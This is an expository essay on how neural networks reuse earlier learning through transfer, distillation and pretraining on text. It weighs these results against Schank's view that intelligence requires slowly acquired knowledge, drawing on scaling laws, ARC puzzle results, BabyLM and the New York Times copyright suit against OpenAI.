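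When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the networks performed better than the researchers had expected. The new task had about 645,000 pictures, plenty for a network to learn from, but networks with copied layers were still 1.6% more accurate on average than those trained on the new task alone. Longer training doesn't explain this, because networks that spent the extra time on a single task didn't improve by a comparable amount. Transfer worked less well when one task consisted of man-made objects and the other of natural ones.

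Researchers working on language had less success at first. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea was sound but that people were fine-tuning badly, so the corrections for a new task tended to destroy what the network had already learned. Their method, ULMFiT, makes smaller corrections in the lower layers and unfreezes the layers one at a time, starting with the last.

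"Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification" describes a network that first learned to predict the words of 28,595 Wikipedia articles. It then practised on text like that of the target task, and finally learned to classify that text using labelled examples. With 100 labelled film reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. With 100 labelled news articles, it matched one trained on 2,000. The hundredfold saving claimed in the paper's abstract applies only to film reviews, and only if the network also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The advantage was much smaller for large collections. On a set of 5,500 questions, pretraining cut the error from 10.67% to 5.69%, but with 120,000 news articles, it only cut it from 5.52% to 5.38%.

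### How much data a head start is worth

Three years later, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried to find a general measure of the benefit of pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, they trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, and others had first been trained on English text.

Suppose that a pretrained model reaches a certain error after fine-tuning on a certain amount of Python. A model of the same size that starts from random weights would need more Python to do as well. Hernandez and colleagues called the additional amount the "effective data transferred", $D_T$. They found that

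$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted constants were $k = 1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, which is roughly the length of a short novel:

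$$D_T = 1.9\times10^4 \times (3\times10^5)^{0.18} \times (4\times10^7)^{0.38} \approx 1.9\times10^4 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4\times10^8.$$

By the formula, pretraining was worth about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times the Python the model trained on. The researchers' chart of their measurements shows roughly 1,000 times for the same case. An error of a factor of two is tolerable because the formula covers several orders of magnitude, but its constants are approximate.

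Because $\alpha$ is small, the transferred data grows slowly as the fine-tuning data increases. Ten times as much Python raises it by only half, and the multiplier drops from 475 to about 72. A larger model gets more out of its pretraining. Since $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, making the model ten times bigger increases the transferred data about as much as using a hundred times more Python. Models trained from scratch on a small amount of code eventually stopped improving with size, while the pretrained ones kept improving.

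The English text came to 24 billion characters, so in the worked example it took around 170 characters of English to save one character of Python. That is very inefficient for anyone who can get enough Python, but well worth it for someone who can't or who got the pretrained model for free.

The researchers worried that scraps of Python in the English text might explain the whole effect. They estimated that about 0.3% Python would be enough, so they added that much. If the scraps had been responsible, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times, which suggests that most of the transfer came from English.

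The formula works only when data for the new task is scarce, at most a tenth of what the model could make good use of. It was also derived from a single target language. Later researchers have tried to extend it. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varied both the length of pretraining and the amount of fine-tuning data across several collections of text. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025), a study of images, the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on later performance, followed by the size of the model and then the amount of fine-tuning data.

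Theorists are still working out whether pretraining gives a learner only a fixed head start or also makes its error fall faster with each further example. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, investigate this for a simple statistical model. They note that earlier work hadn't clearly established when transfer gives a strictly better rate than learning from either body of data alone.

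### When starting from scratch is just as good

Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that many comparisons had been unfair to networks without pretraining because training ended too soon. With a typical fine-tuning schedule, their pretrained network scored 40.3 at finding objects and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. The score is out of 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. After three times as much training, the pretrained network scored 41.1 and the one trained from scratch scored 41.3.

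They then repeated the comparison with fewer photographs of the new task:

| Training photographs | Best score, pretrained | Best score, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Longer training can make up for a lack of pretraining, but only if there is enough data. With 10,000 photographs, a network trained from scratch needed nearly four times as many training steps to match a pretrained one. It never caught up when given only 1,000, because it learned those photographs just as thoroughly but did very poorly on new ones.

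The network trained from scratch needed roughly as much computation to catch up as pretraining and fine-tuning took together. It had to learn about edges and textures, which the other network got from its borrowed weights. This is good evidence for the charitable reading of Schank, that someone has to do the work at least once.

What a network has learned from one set of images may also be poorly suited to another task. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the retina, where a few tiny red dots can be a sign of diabetic eye disease. ImageNet consists mostly of pictures of large, obvious subjects such as dogs. Each network's score was the probability that it ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one. With about 200,000 retinal photographs, a standard network scored 96.4% when trained from scratch and 96.7% with ImageNet pretraining. A network about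 a twentieth of the size scored 95.8% either way.

Even with only 5,000 photographs, much of the benefit of pretraining came from choosing a network that was too big. Pretraining raised the large network's score from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a smaller one scored 93.6% from scratch and 93.9% with pretraining. Raghu and colleagues also found that a network trained much faster even if it took over only the general size of the pretrained weights and none of the patterns in them, so part of the gain in speed didn't depend on learned knowledge.

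More recent medical results are more favorable to pretraining. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), pretraining improved accuracy on four retinal tasks by 5.18% to 18.41%, with the largest gain for diabetic eye disease. The measures differ from those behind the 2019 result, and the gains were largest on difficult tasks, so the new finding does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. The researchers think pretraining is especially useful when a network must make fine distinctions from limited data.

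*Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget* (2026) reports that radiotherapy models pretrained on unlabelled medical scans, rather than everyday photographs, beat models trained from scratch at every amount of labelled data, though only slightly on some tasks. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) compared 21 pretrained models with two that started from random weights. One of those two came near the bottom at outlining kidney tumours and blood vessels in the brain. The paper cautions against concluding that training from scratch is generally preferable, which suggests that at least one of the two did reasonably well on at least one task.

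Pretraining can even do harm. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest models on a very large amount of Python, those that had trained on English first ended up worse than those that hadn't, and more Python didn't fix this. The researchers called the effect "ossification" and compared it to an athlete who has picked up bad habits, though they acknowledged that better tuning might have helped.

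A similar problem has since turned up in larger models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that prolonged pretraining can make a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning damages it. After fine-tuning, a model with a billion weights did over 2% worse if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the damage is greatest when the new task is unlike the old one.

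### Small networks and ARC puzzles

In 2025 several very small networks with no general pretraining did surprisingly well on ARC, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. As *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, shapes and counting, not language or facts about the world. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder version of the original set, ARC-AGI-1.

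Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, went furthest in avoiding earlier learning. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It looks for the shortest description of all the puzzle's grids, on the theory that a short description must use the puzzle's rule, which can then supply the missing grid. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

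*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. The model keeps a proposed answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each of up to sixteen rounds, it revises the notes several times and then revises the answer. Its design is a simpler version of the one in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which had 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 examples. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's large language models, solved 4.9% of ARC-AGI-2.

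The large models soon passed it. Google's next version, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 later that year. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at about $31 a puzzle, with software that has the model check and revise its answers. Small networks have also improved, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 16.0% for one called URM.

| System | Starting point | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
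| CompressARC | random weights, one puzzle at a time | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | random weights, ARC puzzles only | 8% |
| URM | random weights, ARC puzzles only | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general pretraining | 4.9% |
| NVARC (winner of the 2025 competition) | pretraining and artificial puzzles | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | general pretraining | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | general pretraining | 54% |

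These scores don't all come from the same set of hidden puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

It is also debatable how much prior training and human knowledge the small networks avoid. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes training them on known ARC puzzles for up to a million passes, and calls this stage pretraining. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that many ARC systems rely on assumptions built in by their designers and on large numbers of altered copies of each puzzle. By recolouring a puzzle a thousand times, for example, designers teach the network that the particular colours don't matter.

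*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested a small vision network on 1,600 puzzles of this type. Trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the tests, more than some much larger pretrained models but fewer than the newest ones. With 24 examples of each, it solved 77.4% and beat every pretrained model in the study, though those models had apparently used only the original three. As with the photographs, pretraining matters most when there are few examples to learn from.

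This does little to weaken Schank's premise that intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge. Chollet designed the puzzles so that knowledge would be of little use, and a network that can solve them still lacks everyday knowledge, such as what a waitress is.

### Distillation

A network can reuse another's weights only if the two share a design or at least some layers. A phone can't run a model with hundreds of billions of weights, even if its owner can easily copy the file. Distillation avoids both limits by training a smaller network, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

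In the version that Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text is "John finished his hamburger and asked for the", and the teacher gives "check" a probability of 0.90, "bill" 0.09 and "menu" 0.01. An ordinary training text contains only the word that came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that "bill" would have been a reasonable choice, and a better one than "menu".

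The small probabilities carry much of this information, so the next step is to make them bigger. The teacher calculates each probability from a raw score $z_i$, and dividing all the scores by a "temperature" $T$ evens them out:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 2$, the three probabilities become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The student makes its own prediction $p_i$ at the same temperature, and its error is

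$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i.$$

Backpropagation then adjusts the student's weights, and the process repeats with the next example. After training, the student's temperature returns to 1.

Hinton and his colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. On 10,000 test digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained on its own made 146. When the smaller network was trained as a student of the large one, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted one setting, the student's overall tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

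Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, allow a simpler method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek had R1 solve many problems, discarded wrong or unreadable solutions, and added some ordinary writing tasks, for a total of about 800,000 examples. It then fine-tuned smaller models to predict these texts token by token.

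One student, a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model directly, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that version solved 47.0%. DeepSeek reported only one such run, so a better recipe for the direct training might have narrowed the gap.

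Later in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared the processor time and results of reinforcement learning and distillation, starting from the same model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while distillation took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%. In this version of distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher assesses every token of it. That probably explains most of the saving, because a reward at the end gives very little information, as Turing warned. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, and the student had already had one round of distillation before the comparison.

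### Weights that no one trained on the task

Some researchers have tried to skip even the fine-tuning by using one network to generate the weights of another, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with their "genome" networks.

In 2021 Boris Knyazev and colleagues trained a generator on a million different network designs. Given a design that was not in its training set, it could produce all the weights in under a second. For a standard network with 24 million weights, the result classified about 60% of small photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and well over 90% for ordinary training. The generator had been trained on photographs from the same collection, so only the network design was new.

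Text-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in 2025, also works on new tasks. The user describes a task in a sentence or two, and Text-to-LoRA generates a small set of changes to the weights of an existing language model. On tasks it hadn't been trained on, these changes worked better than a single set trained on all its training tasks together, but generally not as well as changes trained on the new task itself. Text-to-LoRA had been trained on several hundred other tasks, and the language model it modifies had already learned a lot.

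Boya Zeng and colleagues have since cast doubt on a related approach, in which the generator learns from a collection of trained networks and then produces new ones like them. In 2025 they examined four such methods and found that the output was mostly copies or simple blends of networks in the collection. If that is right, these generators use a lot of computation to do little more than copy existing networks. A generator that could write useful weights for a task without extensive training of its own would be close to a magic bullet, but nobody has built one.

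### Who paid for the learning

The student that DeepSeek distilled is free to download, so anyone can use it and skip all its training. DeepSeek skipped the student's pretraining because Alibaba had already paid for that, but it did have to train the teacher, R1. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, and the further training in reasoning at about $294,000. Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries. OpenAI claimed at the time to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had also paid for part of the training.

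One machine can skip nearly all the learning that another has done. Schank's statement that an intelligent machine must "slowly accumulate information" is false if it applies to every machine, and his 1991 advice to sell shells with the knowledge already in them has turned out much better. Someone still has to do the original learning, but downloading the result divides that work among more users, which is why the number of tasks matters in the formula.

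Reuse also does less to help a laboratory surpass the existing models, because a leading laboratory has no better model to copy. In its own experiments, DeepSeek found distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond the present limits of intelligence might still need more powerful models and more reinforcement learning.

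## Pretraining on text as a test of the argument

A laboratory with no better model to copy has to start with random weights, and it usually trains them first on a huge quantity of text. Language models are the hardest case for Schank's acquisition premise because nobody enters the facts by hand, and during pretraining the model learns from text without asking questions or having conversations.

### Predicting the next word

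Suppose a newspaper story contains the sentence "The mayor denied the allegations", and the network has to predict the last word from the first four. To keep the example small, suppose its vocabulary has only three words. The network gives each word a raw score, and the formula from the account of distillation, with the temperature set to 1, turns the scores into probabilities.

| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
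|---|---|---|---|
| allegations | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| report | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |
| soup | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |

The word that came next was "allegations", so the error is $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$. Calculus gives a simple rule for the correction. Each score should move in proportion to

$$t_i - p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the word's probability and $t_i$ is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for the others. After one full step, the error is $-\ln 0.46 \approx 0.78$. Real training takes much smaller steps, and backpropagation passes the correction down to the weights.

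The correction also lowers the probability of "report", although a mayor could well deny a report. Other stories will raise it again, but few will raise the probability of "soup". Over billions of such corrections, the weights come to reflect what officials tend to deny, because this improves the predictions.

In Schank's laboratory, somebody would have had to decide that accusations and denials were worth including, write them in a formal notation, and index them so that the program could find them at the right moment. Schank thought indexing was the central problem. His favourite example was a friend who heard that Schank's wife always overcooked his steak, and was reminded of an English barber who wouldn't cut his hair short enough. Schank's explanation was that both memories shared a label, roughly "someone agreed to serve me and didn't do it the way I asked". Nobody writes such labels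 for a language model, so if it can connect the steak with the haircut, the connection is a byproduct of predicting words.

People still choose the text. For GPT-3, the model OpenAI published in 2020, filtered web pages made up about 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of what the model trained on. OpenAI gave extra weight to smaller collections that it considered better, including pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. No one went through the text to pick out facts for the model.

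### The newspaper in the training data

Schank probably named the *New York Times* only as an example of what an informed person reads. In December 2023, the newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to its complaint, its website was the third-largest source in a filtered English portion of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, behind Wikipedia and a database of patents. The website contributed about 100 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the portion's roughly 156 billion. If a daily issue runs to 100,000 words, 100 million tokens is about two years of reading the paper every day.

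OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief filed in September, confirms that the company's training data included news articles, both in a filtered version of Common Crawl and in other datasets it built. OpenAI maintains that it wanted broad, diverse text for a general-purpose model and did not target news. But Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes an unsealed message in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the models "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". The models could have become good at this without OpenAI targeting news, since news is written to a pattern and many other pages discuss the same events.

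The words "every day" in Schank's condition are harder to satisfy than the choice of newspaper. Pretraining ends on some date, and the weights contain nothing about later events. OpenAI's browsing service fetches current pages when a user asks about such events. In the company's example, ChatGPT goes through fifty sources on hurricanes and returns a summary with links. This looks more like reading the morning paper, but it doesn't change the weights, and Schank wanted a machine whose knowledge would change as it read.

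The court has to decide whether training on the articles was "fair use", an exception in American copyright law. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that the models learn from the works and don't reproduce them, while the publishers call it unlicensed copying that yields competing products (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the question without a trial. The Justice Department has backed OpenAI. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November and had not ruled by the middle of that month. In a separate case, an appeals court revived a suit against OpenAI by two other media companies in early December (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright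 Suit Against OpenAI*).

GPT-3 learned from text without asking questions or conversing, although its training data included a great many conversations between other people. Pinker considers this lack of conversation a real difference from how children learn. He notes that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, because they need somebody to talk to them about what is going on around them.

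### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's researchers, led by Tom Brown, then tested it without fine-tuning, so its weights didn't change. They gave it solved examples of a task, often between ten and a hundred, followed by a new question, and let it continue the text.

GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The best comparable system, which had trained on the quiz and could look things up in Wikipedia, got 68%. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When people read short news articles and tried to tell which ones GPT-3 had written, they were right 52% of the time. Schank had once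 imagined a program that would work as an editorial writer. GPT-3 could imitate the prose, but it made up the news because it had no way of finding out what had happened.

Later models improved on GPT-3 across the board. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics, where guessing would score 25%. Models passed 90% in 2024, which leaves little room for improvement because about 6% of the questions contain mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test of science questions, people with doctorates in the subject score about 70%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% in November 2025. As of late 2026, both tests are too easy to distinguish the leading models. OpenAI told the court in September that over a billion people use its language models.

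These later scores also reflect the fine-tuning and the large amount of reinforcement learning that developers now add after pretraining. GPT-3's results are clearer evidence about pretraining itself, and they were already far beyond anything Schank's programs or Cyc could do.

### A thousand worked solutions

Two experiments from early 2025 suggest how much later training can draw on pretraining. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, with worked solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 of them, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On the thirty problems of AIME 2024, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. It got 16 right when trained on all 59,000 solutions, and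 11 when trained on a random 1,000.

Yixin Ye and colleagues did much the same with 800 examples and reached 63%. An older Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same examples, scored only about 9%. The older model had much weaker pretraining, so this is good evidence that the newer one didn't learn mathematics from scratch from the 800 examples. Ye and colleagues concluded that a model that already has the knowledge needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of Muennighoff's co-authors, discusses such results under the heading "pretraining as the foundation of capability".

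The figure of a thousand examples understates the training involved, however. The Qwen model that both groups started from had already been trained to follow instructions on more than a million examples, and its pretraining included a great deal of mathematics. Some of what the thousand examples brought out may have been close to recall. The comparison with the older model also supports Schank's knowledge premise, since the same demonstrations achieved little with a model that had less knowledge to draw on.

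### A child's words and a model's tokens

Recordings of families suggest that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. A child in a talkative household therefore hears at most about 100 million words by age thirteen.

The leading American laboratories no longer publish how much text they use, but some makers of downloadable models do. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the ratio is

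$$\frac{36\times10^{12} \times 0.75}{10^{8}} = \frac{2.7\times10^{13}}{10^{8}} = 270{,}000.$$

At 100,000 words an issue, Schank's machine would have to read the newspaper every day for about 740,000 years to read as much text as Qwen3 was trained on. The conversion is rough because Qwen3's text is in 119 languages and other models generated some of it, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

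Pinker estimated that GPT-3's training text contained half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, and pointed out that children "get pretty good after 3 years". His figure is somewhat high. The collection contained about half a trillion tokens, and training used 300 billion of them, or about 225 billion words. That is still more than 2,000 times what a thirteen-year-old has heard. Pinker takes the gap as evidence that people don't learn language the way GPT-3 does.

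One reply is that words are the wrong thing to count. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who doubts that text is enough, counts what children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, that makes

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

which is about as much as 36 trillion tokens take up on a disk. The sum is right, but children who are born blind also learn to speak, and not much later than others. Sight can't be the main reason that a child needs so few words. The brain that a child inherits may be a better explanation, though it is hard to put a number on that.

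### Training on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard training set includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simplified encyclopaedia articles.

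In the first year, the best entries scored higher overall than a model trained on trillions of words. The tests leaned heavily on grammar, which makes this less surprising. One test gives the model two sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and checks which one it assigns a higher probability. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. It assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 86% of the time. On a similar test of everyday knowledge, including knowledge about objects, space and other people, it scored about 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

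This is the competition's most informative result for Schank's argument. A network can apparently learn much of English grammar from what a child hears, but it learns very little about the world from the same words. The child also learns about the world in other ways.

The organisers also found in 2024 that entries that used more computation tended to do better, so they limited computation in 2025. The best entries that year again used new network designs and training objectives, and some beat the previous winners. Entries that trained the model on easy text first had mostly gained little in the first year. A new category in 2025 let a larger model give feedback to the small one, with some good results. But the larger model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so the small model benefited indirectly from text beyond the limit.

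In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how much more a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. They trained on only 200 million tokens. Repeating the text and enlarging the network eventually made the predictions worse, because the network memorised its examples. They got much better results by penalising large weights about thirty times as strongly as usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that, with enough computation, these methods could match ordinary training with about a fifth of the data. They also distilled most of the benefit of averaging into a single smaller network.

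Yang studied how a pretrained model can learn the contents of a small collection of documents, a process he judged still "highly data-inefficient" in March 2026. His remedy is to have a language model rewrite the documents in many ways and then train on the results. In the experiment behind that chapter, 1.3 million tokens of articles and stories became 455 million. After training on these, an 8-billion-weight model answered 56% of the questions about the texts correctly without looking at them, compared with 39% before. Training on the originals alone didn't help. A person who has read a story once can usually answer questions about it, so the gap between people and models is still large. A fivefold saving would only reduce a ratio of 270,000 to 54,000.

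### Whether it is understanding

Many critics accept all of this but deny that the models understand anything, much as Schank dismissed machine learning as word counting. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those surveyed, 51% thought so and 49% didn't.

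Test scores can't easily settle the matter. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an earlier language model from Google, did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers noticed that words such as "not" predicted many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. A much bigger model could be relying on clues too subtle for anyone to notice. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast relying on such clues with human understanding, which they compare to the way Newton's account of the planets explains many observations with a few causes.

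In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested almost exactly that comparison. They trained a network of the kind used for language models on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very well. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned something equivalent to Newton's law. But the forces it predicted followed no sensible law, and the formula that best fit them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. So accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a theory like Newton's. A language model has one advantage over this network, because its training text includes Newton's law.

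A second group that included Vafa asked language models to define concepts and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply a concept they had just defined. A model might explain a rhyme scheme perfectly and then write a line that didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme that well would rarely make this mistake.

A study published in March 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives evidence on the other side. It traced how one of the models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, which the sentence doesn't mention, and this activity led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore combining two facts, not just recalling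 a memorised sentence. The researchers cautioned that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Mitchell and Krakauer cite the view that language models are compressed stores of human knowledge, more like libraries than intelligent agents. Figures from the Times lawsuit suggest that the models can seldom reproduce the texts they were trained on. OpenAI told the court that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated one of the publishers' articles word for word. The publishers' own experts used over 250 million prompts to try to force copying, and by OpenAI's account they got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. These figures come from one party, and OpenAI also trains its models to refuse such requests, which partly explains the low rate in ordinary conversations. The figures count against the idea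 that a model mostly stores text, but they don't show that it understands what it has retained.

Pinker's position has held up only in part. He called GPT-3 "fundamentally a text extrapolator" and wrote that nobody used it to answer email or draft a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use its successors for both. He also admitted that such networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. None of this affects his argument that they don't learn as children do. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether such networks understand. Some of their answers come from combining facts in a way that deserves to be called understanding, others come from something much shallower, and the two can look the same from outside.

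### Three readings of the result

Even if language models have acquired a good deal of knowledge, someone who thinks Schank was right can point to the amount of text they needed. The models became useful only after training on more words than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. The winning BabyLM model, trained on about as many words as a child encounters, learned grammar but little else.

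Schank wanted a vast quantity of knowledge, with each piece carefully fitted to the earlier ones. But in pretraining, the computer shuffles the documents and applies the same correction rule to a comma as to the date of a war. If this counts as painstaking, then so does any process that uses a lot of data, and his claim could never have turned out false. Kim's results also suggest that some of the data is unnecessary.

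Others can say that Schank was wrong, because the machine he mocked in 1991, one that makes unplanned connections, looks a lot like a large language model. Such a model learned about mayors, hamburgers and patent law through one general procedure, and its programmers didn't have to know anything about these subjects.

But that machine was supposed to avoid acquiring knowledge, and pretraining without text would produce nothing. Schank was wrong about who would have to represent and index the knowledge, but right that it had to come from somewhere. Sutton, whose essay supports this reading, has since criticised language models for depending on what people have written.

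That dependence suggests that the machine instead borrowed what people had already learned through hard experience. The network could learn what mayors deny only because reporters had questioned mayors and editors had thought the answers worth printing. A spokesman for the Times made a commercial version of this point when he said that AI companies should pay for "the content that makes their products possible", as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) reports.

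The best objection is that people get knowledge from others too. Schank's ten-year-old didn't work out for herself that the earth goes round the sun, and nobody concludes that she doesn't really know it. The network also had to infer what writers leave out, such as that the customer sits down before he orders.

This objection shows that borrowing can involve real learning, but there must still be someone to borrow from. A child with nobody to learn from could still find out that soup is hot, whereas a language model can learn this only because people found it out and wrote about it. The borrowing account therefore explains more of the evidence than the other two. It explains why programmers could skip the work that proved too much for Cyc, why the same procedure yields so little knowledge of the world from 100 million words, and why so much text was necessary when each sentence contains so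 little of what its author knew.

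## What pretraining passes on besides facts

Facts about everyday things such as soup have to come from people, but pretraining may also teach skills, such as connecting a pronoun with a name from the previous page. If a network could learn these skills from easily generated artificial data, nobody would have to collect text for that part of its training. Researchers have tested this by training networks on data that contains no facts, then measuring how much better or faster they learn from ordinary text or photographs.

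### Music, nonsense and fractals

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each network on material other than human language, then froze everything except the numbers that represent individual words and trained those on Spanish. The network could learn Spanish vocabulary this way, but it had to connect the words using what it had learned before.

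They measured the result as perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average error per word. A perplexity of 100 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

| First training material | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random Spanish words, at their usual frequencies | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 256 |
| Pairs of matching symbols, nested | 171 |
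| Java program code, without comments | 139 |

The random words were the control. They shared their vocabulary with the Spanish test, while the music used only 310 symbols and no words, yet the music roughly halved the perplexity. Pairs of symbols that crossed helped just as much as nested pairs, so the networks seem to have benefited from practice at matching things up rather than from nesting in particular. Because of the freezing, the experiment can't show how much ordinary training a start like this would save. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) returns to music and suggests some parallels with language, for example between a theme that comes back at the end of a piece and a verb that has to agree with a subject some distance before it.

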